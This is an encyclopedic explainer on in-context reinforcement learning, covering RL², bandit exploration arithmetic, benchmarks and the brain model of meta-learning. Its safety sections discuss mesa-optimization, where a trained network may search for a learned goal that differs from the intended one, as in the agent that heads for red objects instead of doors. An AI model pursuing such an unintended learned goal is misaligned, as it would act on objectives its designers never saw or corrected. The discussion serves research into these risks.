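# In-context reinforcement learning and the question of learned goal-seeking

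## Reinforcement learning, hidden tasks and the idea of a learned optimizer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Normally, a training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the weights, the numerical parameters of the agent's neural network. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed. The agent receives its own history of actions and rewards as input, and it gets better at an unfamiliar task as that history grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to two 2016 papers, one of them on RL², a network trained on many tasks so that it would learn new ones quickly. The name comes from a 2023 paper on algorithm distillation, a method for training a network to imitate another learner's progress.

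AI safety researchers are interested in these agents because a network that contains a learning procedure might also contain a goal, possibly not the one its designers intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this worry under the name mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They thought the two 2016 papers came closer to producing mesa-optimization than any other machine learning research of the time. Whether they were right depends on what such agents compute.

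### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state, say a square in a maze. It takes an action, and two things follow: the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of the environment between two resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

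G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes in data from the task and outputs a policy. This definition covers anything that turns experience into behaviour, however it works internally.

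The bandit is the smallest task that still poses a learning problem. It has one state and several arms, like a row of slot machines, and each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player does not know. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019), Thompson stated the problem in 1933 and Robbins restated it in 1952, apparently unaware of the earlier work. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the expected total reward from always pulling the best arm minus the expected total reward from the player's choices over the same number of pulls. If the machine is drawn from a known distribution (the prior), the average regret over that distribution is the Bayesian regret.

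### When the agent cannot see which task it has

A policy that looks only at the current state is enough when the task never changes, but it fails when the agent faces one of many tasks and is not told which. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a goal somewhere on the circle's edge. The agent sees its own position but not the goal. If it walks north, finds nothing and returns to the centre, a policy that reads only its position is as likely to send it north again as it was the first time, because the agent can rule out north only by remembering that it has been there.

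Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which part of the state is hidden. The full state is the task's identity plus the ordinary state, and the agent observes the ordinary state, its last action and its last reward. The best policy depends on the whole history of observations, or on a belief state, which summarizes everything the history reveals about which task the agent faces. For a bandit, this summary is short. Kaelbling (1996), in *Dynamic-Programming Approach*, uses a table of how many times the player has pulled each arm and how many of those pulls won, since the order of wins and losses adds no information.

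### Why two pulls are enough for exploration

A machine has two arms. The player knows that arm A pays 1 with probability 0.55. The player does not know arm B's probability of paying 1 and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior).

With one pull left, arm A is worth 0.55 and arm B is worth 0.50, the average of the uniform distribution. The player should pull A.

With two pulls left, pulling A twice earns 1.10. Pulling A first and B second earns only 1.05, and the first pull teaches the player nothing, since A's odds are no secret. Pulling B first earns 0.50 on average and also changes the belief state. Under a uniform prior, the expected payoff of an arm after w wins and l losses is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). Half the time B wins. Its expected payoff then rises to 2/3, which beats 0.55, so the player pulls it again. The other half of the time B loses, its expected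 payoff falls to 1/3, and the player goes back to A. The total is

0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

which is a little more than 1.10. So the player should start with the arm that looks worse.

Kaelbling's general method starts with the belief states where no pulls remain, which all have a value of zero, and works backwards one pull at a time to find the better arm in each belief state. One more step backwards gives the figures for three pulls.

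| Pulls left | Arm A every time | Arm B first, then the best choice each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.725 |

The player tries B because what it learns may help it earn more on later pulls. With only one pull, it would choose A. An agent can therefore explore just by maximizing its return, without a separate reward for curiosity. But if A paid 0.56 instead of 0.55, a player with two pulls should stay with A, because the break-even point is 5/9, or about 0.556.

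A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest expected return possible, given the distribution of tasks and what the agent has observed so far. Such a policy can still lose. A player who knew B's probability in advance would earn about 1.30 on average over two pulls, so even the Bayes-optimal policy has a Bayesian regret of about 0.19 here.

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, is a common shortcut that does worse. *A Bit Better?* (2021) defines it as picking each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the history. With one pull left on this machine, it would choose B 45% of the time, because B is the better arm whenever its payout probability exceeds 0.55. It would earn about 0.53 instead of 0.55. On larger tasks the gap can be wide. In an example in *VariBAD* (2019), a paper on training networks to approximate Bayes-optimal play, posterior sampling needed six episodes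 to match what a Bayes-optimal agent did from its second. But the same paper calls the exact solution intractable for all but the smallest tasks, because the number of belief states grows too quickly.

### Outer training and the inner learner

Researchers therefore train networks to approximate the solution, which is how in-context reinforcement learning arose. This training, called meta-training, covers a distribution of tasks. A researcher draws a task from the distribution, and the network plays it for a lifetime, a run of consecutive episodes across which it keeps its memory. A conventional algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the return over the whole lifetime, and the researcher draws another task. Some later methods train the network to imitate recorded behaviour instead. After this slow outer training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the network's activations, the values that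 flow through it as it runs, still change with every reward it receives. The inner learner is whatever procedure the network runs in those activations to improve at the task. Beck and colleagues call the two processes the outer loop and the inner loop.

The inner learner's exploration depends on which rewards the outer training counts. Some set-ups start each lifetime with free episodes, whose rewards do not enter the score. If the first pull on the two-armed machine were free, trying B would raise the expected payoff of the second pull from 0.55 to about 0.61, a much larger gain than when the first pull counts.

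If a network trains on millions of such machines, and both pulls count, the outer training will push it towards pulling B first, then B again after a win or A after a loss. The network can learn this without anyone writing Bayes' rule into it, and without the network containing the rule at all. High returns are therefore weak evidence about how a network computes its decisions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that transformers trained to predict the best arm of a bandit violate conditions that any exact posterior sampler must meet, even when they get about as much reward as Thompson sampling does.

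### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal computation, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, qualifies because it searches over weights, and so does a program that compares many possible plans and picks the best. A bottle cap does not qualify, because a person, not the cap, searched for a shape that would keep the water in. When the outer training process, which they call the "base optimizer", produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the objective it searches with its mesa-objective.

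The designers choose the objective of the outer training but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective led to good performance on the training tasks. The paper's toy example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may still navigate competently but go to a red object instead of a door.

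The paper separates the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from all of the system's behaviour. On the two-armed machine, one program could follow a stored table of three entries, worked out before it runs: pull B first, pull B again after a win, and pull A after a loss. Another could store the payoff probabilities and compute the best plan afresh before each pull, as Kaelbling's method does. Both make the same choices, so an observer would infer that both aim to maximize the payout. Only the second program searches when it runs, so only it has a mesa-objective.

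Training has a reason to prefer programs of the second kind when tasks are many, and Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of it. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Let the outer training have P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can apply x bits of its own while it runs costs f(x) of the budget, and the rest spreads thinly over all N tasks. Each task then gets

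(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. An extra bit at run time pays for itself as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. If the price were 50 bits, it would be a bad deal with 10 kinds of task and a very good one with 1,000. The paper admits that the assumptions are questionable, and the requirement that every task need its own separate policy seems to me the weakest of them.

The paper describes its assumptions as questionable. The most doubtful is that each task has a separate policy, since real tasks have a lot in common.

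The paper also concedes that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. It assumes that search is enough to give a system a coherent goal, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Selection and control

The alignment researcher Abram Demski took up that last point in *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 paper. He splits optimization into two clusters. A selection process, such as neural network training or natural selection, can try any option in its space, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process has a single path through the world, and every adjustment counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course but cannot go back and fly the route again.

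The 2019 definition covers selection but leaves out control, and Demski doubted that this was the right distinction to make. A thermostat steers a room towards a temperature by correcting deviations, without any search. A plant does something similar in a far more complicated way, and it achieves quite a lot without an explicit target inside it. A powerful controller of this type could push the world into a state nobody wanted, though in Demski's view not through an explicitly planned betrayal, the scenario that most worried Hubinger and colleagues. One kind can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to win, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible games.

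Demski classes the bandit as a control problem because each pull brings a real payout as well as information. Every agent that learns a task in context is therefore a controller when viewed from outside. The open question is whether it also performs selection internally. The three-entry table is a simple controller, like a thermostat, while the program that plans before each pull is a controller that searches internally. Demski calls the distinction between selection and control a conceptual cluster and does not define it formally, so some networks may fit neither description well.

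### Four questions

How relevant an in-context learner is to the worry about mesa-optimization depends on four questions. The first is whether the agent learns beyond its training tasks. Moeini and colleagues describe a deflationary hypothesis about the early agents, called task inference, in which the network works out which training task most resembles the current one and acts as if it were in that task. Task inference can produce excellent play, and the Bayes-optimal player on the two-armed machine does nothing else. But an agent limited to it can only choose among behaviours it learned in training.

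The table and the planner can get the same score on the task, so researchers cannot tell from the score whether the model searches internally. They have to look at its activations or find situations in which the two kinds of program would behave differently.

An agent on a new task might pursue the reward it now observes, the outcome its outer training rewarded, or something that merely correlated with reward during training, as red did with doors. As long as these coincide, good performance is equally consistent with all three.

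Hubinger and colleagues model the optimization applied to each task as coming partly from the outer training and partly from the network as it runs. A network that adds a few bits of optimization to an enormous amount of outer training will mostly do what the training prepared it to do, but one that supplies most of the bits itself could arrive at behaviour that nobody saw or could correct during training.

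## RL² and the first agents trained to learn within a task

In 2016 two research groups trained recurrent neural networks to learn new tasks from reward while their weights stayed fixed. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley and OpenAI tried to make deep reinforcement learning agents learn faster. An agent needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master one Atari game, while the human player it was compared with needed two hours. The group attributed the difference to the agent's lack of prior knowledge and proposed to supply that knowledge by training one network on many tasks. The name RL² refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one.

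Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at nearly the same design in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2001 that a recurrent network with fixed weights could learn a new function from examples if it received the correct answer to the previous example as an input. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the network's last action and the reward that followed.

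### One step of the network

A recurrent network reads its inputs one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In RL² the network receives four inputs at every step: the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It combines these with the old hidden state to compute a new one, which sets the probability of each action:

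hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

Here h is the hidden state, s the observation, a the action, r the reward and d the flag. The network samples its next action from these probabilities, the environment returns a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, h contained 256 numbers. Everything the network learns about a task has to fit into those numbers, because the weights inside f and π no longer change.

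When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their networks and left the other inputs in place, performance on every bandit task fell to chance. The outer training still used rewards to adjust the weights, but without rewards as input the networks had no way to distinguish good arms from bad ones.

The hidden state survives the end of an episode. If the agent finds the exit of a maze and the environment puts it back at the start, the network still holds whatever it stored about the maze. Only when the task changes does the hidden state go back to its initial value. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, call this the major difference between RL² and simply giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a recurrent network. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the hidden state after each episode, but it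 brought no improvement. (They call the whole run of episodes on one task a trial, and Wang and colleagues call it an episode. Both mean a lifetime.)

### What the objective rewards

The outer training looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ rₜ ],  t = 0, 1, …, nT − 1

where a lifetime has n episodes of T steps each, and the average E runs over the distribution of tasks and over chance events within a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same formula, except that the sum stops at the end of one episode. Duan and colleagues point out that maximizing this sum is equivalent to minimizing regret over the lifetime.

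The outer training encourages exploring and remembering only if they raise this total. In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, each step carried a penalty of 0.04 and reaching the target earned a reward of 1. Their agent needed about 13 fewer steps in its second run through a small maze than in its first, which avoided about 0.53 in penalties, more than half the reward for reaching the target. If the outer training had scored each episode separately, the network would still have gained by using its memory in the second run, but it would not have been rewarded for spending extra steps in the first run to learn the maze's layout.

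The policy that maximizes J is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, which therefore acts as the agent's prior. Later researchers compared such networks with exact Bayesian players.

### Bandits and small decision problems

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits whose arms paid 1 or 0, with each arm's probability of paying 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with Thompson sampling, the Gittins index and UCB1. The Gittins index gives every arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it, and always choosing the highest score is Bayes-optimal for a player who plays forever and discounts later rewards. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average payout of rarely tried arms. The researchers tuned each method's settings for each case and gave the two Bayesian methods, Gittins and Thompson sampling, the true prior. The table shows the average total reward over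 1,000 new bandits in four of the nine cases.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched or slightly beat the other methods when there were few pulls. It could beat the Gittins index because the index is optimal for endless play, and the researchers could only approximate it. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, RL² fell clearly behind, closing about 88% of the performance gap between random choice and the Gittins index.

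The next test used small random decision problems with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The probabilities of moving between states and the average rewards varied between problems. The main comparison was with posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to such problems. At the start of each episode, it draws one possible problem from its posterior distribution and follows the best policy for that problem for the whole episode. The other methods included optimistic variants, which favour actions that might turn out to be good.

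| Episodes | Posterior sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 408.8 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 904.4 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1417.1 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1939.5 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

Ten episodes provide only 100 steps, about two for each of the 50 combinations of state and action, which is too little data to estimate the whole problem well. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well here because the outer training had optimized it for this shortage, so it stopped exploring sooner than the other methods. Its lead disappeared as lifetimes got longer.

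### Was the network or the training at fault?

The network may have fallen short on the 50-armed machine because it could not keep track of 50 arms over 500 pulls, or because the outer training failed to find weights that would let it do so. To test this, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train a network of the same design to copy examples of play generated with the Gittins index. On new machines, this network did as well as the Gittins index.

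So the architecture could support much better play, but the outer reinforcement learning had not found it. The test did not show which part of the outer training was responsible. One candidate is the discount factor, which Duan and colleagues set to 0.99. At that rate, a reward 100 pulls ahead counts for 37% of its value and one 400 pulls ahead for less than 2%, so the training gave little credit for information that would raise rewards late in a 500-pull lifetime. This is my inference, and the researchers did not test it. They conceded that very long lifetimes might also need a better architecture.

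The copy learned from examples of good choices rather than from the formula that produced them. Duan and colleagues did not examine whether it computed anything like an index.

### Mazes seen through a camera

To test the method on more complex inputs, Duan and colleagues put the agent in randomly generated 3D mazes where it saw only images. It trained on 1,000 layouts of small mazes, five cells wide, with two episodes of up to 250 steps in each. The tests used 1,000 other layouts.

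In the small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. In mazes nine cells wide, which the agent had not seen in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second run was no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes. The agent reached the target in more than 95% of runs at both sizes.

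But when the researchers ran the agent for five episodes, its runs got longer again after the second, rising to 43.9 steps in small mazes and 169.3 in large ones. An agent that had learned a general way to improve with experience should have kept its gains. This agent had trained only on two-episode lifetimes, and it also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again in the second episode. The figures come from the best of several training runs, and Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

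### Seven experiments at DeepMind

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a hidden structure that a network could learn to exploit. Most of their networks had only 48 hidden units. They ran six experiments and reinterpreted a seventh by Mirowski and colleagues.

The first experiment used a two-armed bandit whose arms had independent payout probabilities, with 100 pulls per lifetime and 20,000 lifetimes of training. The trained network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they show how the method performs when tuned.

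In the second experiment the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so every pull of one arm also gave information about the other. Networks trained on such machines performed about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, because they relied on a link that no longer existed. Networks trained only on probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well when the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, a harder problem because the arms are closer together.

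The third experiment tested whether the network would give up immediate reward to get information. Of eleven arms, one paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, and that amount revealed which arm paid 5. Each lifetime had five pulls. On the first pull, the revealing arm paid 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any of the others. The network learned to pull it once and then pull the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, searched through the other arms instead. By my calculation, such a search earns an average of 11 over five pulls.

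In the fourth experiment, payout probabilities changed during each lifetime, slowly in some and quickly in others. A good player should give more weight to recent rewards when the odds change quickly. The researchers fitted a model from psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, to the network's choices. The rule moves its estimate of an arm's value towards each new reward by a fixed fraction of the difference between them, called the learning rate. The network's choices fitted the rule best with a higher learning rate in the fast-changing lifetimes, so the network had learned to adjust how quickly it learned. The fit improved further when the researchers added a parameter for unexplained choices, so the network was probably not following the rule exactly.

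The fifth experiment was the two-step task. The sixth adapted a test that the psychologist Harry Harlow had given to monkeys in 1949. The agent saw two unfamiliar images, one of which gave a reward of 1 and the other −1. The same pair came back up to ten times with the sides shuffled, so one guess was enough to identify the right image. The best networks picked it from the second round on, even with 1,000 images that had not appeared in training. But only 43% of training runs with a two-layer memory reached this level, and 26% with a single layer. In the seventh experiment, an agent looked for a goal that moved to a new place in each lifetime. It took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory did not get faster.

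### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of where actions lead to choose the best one. Wang and colleagues had trained their network's weights with a model-free algorithm, and they wanted to know which kind of learner the network would resemble.

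In their version, the agent first chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The better state changes at random between lifetimes, but each action's odds of reaching each state never change.

Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to a win after an unlikely transition. Suppose the agent picks action 1, happens to land in Y and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 1, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner switches to action 2, which is more likely to lead to Y. If the agent started with no idea which state was good, it should now assign probability 0.9 to Y being the good one. Action 2 then has an expected reward of 0.66, compared with 0.34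 for action 1.

The network switched, and across all the combinations of likely and unlikely moves with wins and losses, its choices had the pattern that neuroscientists usually interpret as model-based. If that interpretation were right, outer training by trial and error would have produced a network that plans, which is close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind when they defined mesa-optimizers.

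Wang and colleagues did not claim this much. They cited 2015 work by Akam and colleagues, which showed that a model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network worked like this. The odds of reaching each state were the same in every lifetime, so the outer training could build in a fixed rule that tracks which state seems to be the good one, then chooses action 1 if it is X and action 2 if it is Y. This rule never looks ahead, yet it makes the same choices as a planner. The rule and a planner would choose differently if the odds changed and the agent could observe the new ones, but the experiment kept the odds constant.

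The researchers thought more varied training might lead to real planning, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks that had learned to approximate a planning algorithm on random mazes. They expected networks like theirs to fall in a "grey area between model-free and model-based" learning. Later researchers looked for planning in the activations of trained networks.

### Why the objective can discourage exploration

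Because the objective counts every reward in the lifetime, it should in principle teach a network to explore whenever exploring increases total reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that this can fail. Early in training, the network cannot yet make good use of what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its reward, and the outer training teaches it to avoid exploring. It then never gathers the experience it needs to learn to use information, and it gets stuck.

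On the two-armed machine with the known arm A and the unknown arm B, a Bayes-optimal player with two pulls starts with B. But an untrained network whose second pull is random, whatever happened on the first, earns an average of 1.025 if it starts with B and 1.075 if it starts with A. Training therefore favours starting with A. Once the network always pulls A, it never sees a result from B and cannot learn to respond to one.

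Norman and Clune tested RL² on a larger machine of this type, where the first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best. RL² got a total reward of 56.1, less than half that of Thompson sampling (123.3) or UCB (116.8). Their own method, which trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit and combines them after training, got 127.7. In two navigation tasks that also required giving up reward early on, RL² ended up with close to zero.

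Wang and colleagues' network did learn to give up reward for information on the eleven-armed machine. It may have done so because its training included a bonus for acting randomly, which started high and shrank to zero. The bonus would have kept it trying every arm until it had learned to use the results. The potential gain was also large, since the best arm gave five times as much reward as most of the others.

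### What later researchers made of the method

RL² became the standard baseline for meta-reinforcement learning, but researchers have disagreed about how good it is. Many papers reported that it did badly compared with specialized methods. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, blamed poor implementations. They kept the recipe of a recurrent network and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but changed the algorithm and the length of history the network trains on, and gave separate memories to the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates their value. Their version beat the specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. This fits the conclusion Duan and colleagues drew from their copying experiment, that the outer training was the bottleneck.

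The evidence was thinner for meta-reinforcement learning than for the other problems in that study. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) objected that Ni and colleagues had compared their network with only one specialized meta-learning method and had given their network extra tuning. Even so, Ni and colleagues' network won clearly in only one of four difficult locomotion tasks and lost clearly in two. When Beck and colleagues ran their own experiments, a plain recurrent network equivalent to RL² failed to learn some environments. The best method they tested used the recurrent network as a hypernetwork, which outputs all the weights of a second, smaller network that picks the actions. The recurrent network, as the inner learner, therefore produces a new policy at every step while its own weights stay fixed.

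Transfer to new kinds of task has remained a weakness. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening drawers and picking up objects. RL² reached a success rate of 86.9% on training tasks but only 35.8% on tasks it had not trained on. This was hardly better than the 31.6% reached by MAML, a method that adapts to each new task by adjusting the agent's weights. Researchers later changed the benchmark's reward functions without documenting the change, which made many published comparisons unreliable. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran both methods in *Meta-World+* and found no statistically significant difference between them with the newer rewards.

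Hoppmann and Scholz conclude that RL² improves a little at the start of training on locomotion and robot-arm tasks and then hardly at all. However, they report that it did much better than MAML when a simulated runner faced tasks outside the training distribution, with a reward of around −150 compared with −400 at best for MAML. They could not determine why.

Results on harder benchmarks are similar. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built grid worlds in which hidden rules turn objects into other objects. Some rules lead to dead ends, so an agent has to experiment carefully and remember the results. Their recurrent baseline agent struggled even with the less varied sets of tasks, especially when the tasks were new. Other researchers replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back at the whole history instead of compressing it into a hidden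 state. *AMAGO* (2023) describes a stable way to train such an agent on long histories.

Researchers have since applied the lifetime objective to language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with about 4 billion parameters up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after every failure. The transcript and reflections served as the hidden state. The researchers used one discount factor for steps within an attempt and another across attempts. They set the second at 0.6, so a reward in the third attempt counted for 36% of one in the first. A higher factor across attempts would give the model more reason to explore early.

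Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, success rates were 11 percentage points higher on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 higher on Minesweeper and 19 higher on a simulated shopping site. The gain on Sokoban may have come from learning to make better use of failed attempts, since the whole board is visible from the start and the model has no hidden facts to uncover.

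*MAGE* (2026) trains language models by having them play repeatedly against the same opponent and rewards them only for the final episode. Early losses therefore don't lower the model's reward, so it can use those games to learn how its opponent plays.

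## The prefrontal cortex model and the 2020 dispute over what it showed

Two years after its first bandit experiments, the DeepMind group proposed that the brain learns the way the group's network does. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) argued that dopamine, a chemical messenger, drives a slow outer training process in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and decisions. In their account, the trained cortex then acts as an inner learner that picks up new tasks through changes in its activity. In August 2020 the paper set off an argument among AI safety researchers over whether such a network is a mesa-optimizer.

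### Dopamine as the outer trainer

Most neuroscientists think that brief bursts and dips of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the predicted future reward in a given state, and γ is the discount factor. An animal that expected 0.6 and received 1, with nothing more to come, has an error of +0.4. In this kind of learning, called model-free, a positive error strengthens the connections that led to the action, and a negative one weakens them.

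Two sets of findings did not fit this theory well. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, as though their activity implemented a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge of a task's structure that a purely model-free learner should lack.

Wang and colleagues explained both with three conditions. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain regions it connects to form a recurrent network that receives perceptions, its last action and its last reward. Second, a model-free procedure driven by dopamine adjusts the connections in that network. Third, the animal faces a series of related tasks. Earlier researchers had proposed each condition separately, but Wang and colleagues claimed that the three together are sufficient to produce a second learning algorithm, which runs in the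 network's activity and suits the tasks the animal has faced.

"Sufficient" overstates what the simulations showed. In the simulated version of Harlow's monkey experiment, where the network must learn which of two new images earns a reward, only 14 of 50 training runs reached the best possible performance. Under the three conditions, a network is rewarded for learning within a task, but training may not find a way to do it.

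### The simulations

The researchers used one small recurrent network, with 48 units in most experiments, and looked for the qualitative patterns that neuroscientists had seen in animals. They froze the weights before every test.

The first simulation copied a task in which monkeys chose between two targets by moving their eyes. Each target had a base probability p₀ of paying out, and the longer the monkey ignored a target, the more likely it was to pay. If the monkey last chose a target n trials ago, its chance was

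1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

If the base probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the target with the lower probability gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, after four trials without being chosen, and is briefly the better choice. The monkeys spread their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target had given them. The trained network did the same, even with base probabilities it had not seen in training. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the value of the choice, the same quantities that Tsutsui and colleagues had found in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons.

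The network's method may have been simpler than this list suggests. Judging by the lengths of its runs on each target, it may have visited the poorer target once, then the richer one a fixed number of times, and repeated the cycle. Earlier theorists had shown that the best policy for such tasks has this form.

Another simulation was based on an experiment with monkeys in which one of two targets gave juice, the other gave nothing, and the two swapped from time to time. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed as well, before the monkey had tried it. The simulated prediction errors showed the same effect. In the model, the predicted value V comes from the recurrent network, so anything the network has learned about the swaps also affects the dopamine signal.

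The volatile bandit tested whether the inner learner can differ from the outer one. Behrens and colleagues had given people a two-armed bandit whose odds stayed fixed for one long stretch and reversed every 25 trials in another. People learned faster while the odds were changing. The network did too, as in the 2016 version of the experiment. In addition, 37% of its units tracked how volatile the odds were. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most strongly, the network learned more slowly. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that those units helped set the speed of learning.

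Wang and colleagues also pointed out that the network's learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in its outer training. The sizes of the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the outer rate scales changes to connection weights and the inner rate scales changes to an estimated payout. But the outer rate was constant and the inner one rose and fell with the odds, so the two procedures clearly differed.

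In the dopamine experiment, the researchers simulated rats choosing between a lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky lever that gave 4 with probability 0.5 in some lifetimes and 0.125 in others. The risky lever's average reward was therefore either 2 or 0.5. Stopper and colleagues had altered dopamine in real rats by stimulating particular neurons. The rats chose the risky lever less when the team blocked dopamine after a win on it, and more when the team triggered dopamine after a loss.

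For this test, the part of the network that picks actions received the prediction error in place of the reward. The researchers subtracted 4 from the error after a risky win, or added 1 after a risky loss, and the network's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats'. The standard theory would attribute the rats' behaviour to changes in their synapses, the connections between neurons. The network's weights could not change, so the false signal must have acted as information about the last reward. This is a second possible explanation of the rat experiment, but the test doesn't show which one is correct for rats.

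The group made predictions that could distinguish the two. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex slowly, brief dopamine signals should not change synapses there within seconds, and the group knew of no experiment in which this had happened. Disrupting dopamine during early training should also prevent animals from developing model-based behaviour. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) extended the account to episodic learning, which draws on memories of particular past events. In their version, a single model-free meta-learner learns when to use each kind of learning.

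### Evidence from living brains

The clearest later test used mice. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) noted in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* that evidence for the idea had previously been scarce. Their mice licked left or right to choose between two water spouts. One spout was more likely to give a reward, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many daily sessions the mice got better at following recent rewards, which let the researchers separate slow improvement across sessions from fast learning within a session.

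Researchers gave neurons in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, a light-activated protein that stops synapses from strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. Switching it on after every choice for 30 sessions delayed the mice's improvement. In mice that had already become experts through normal training, the same intervention did not impair learning from trial to trial, but shutting down the region's activity did. As the model predicts, the mice needed plasticity in this region to acquire the skill efficiently, but needed only its activity to use the skill.

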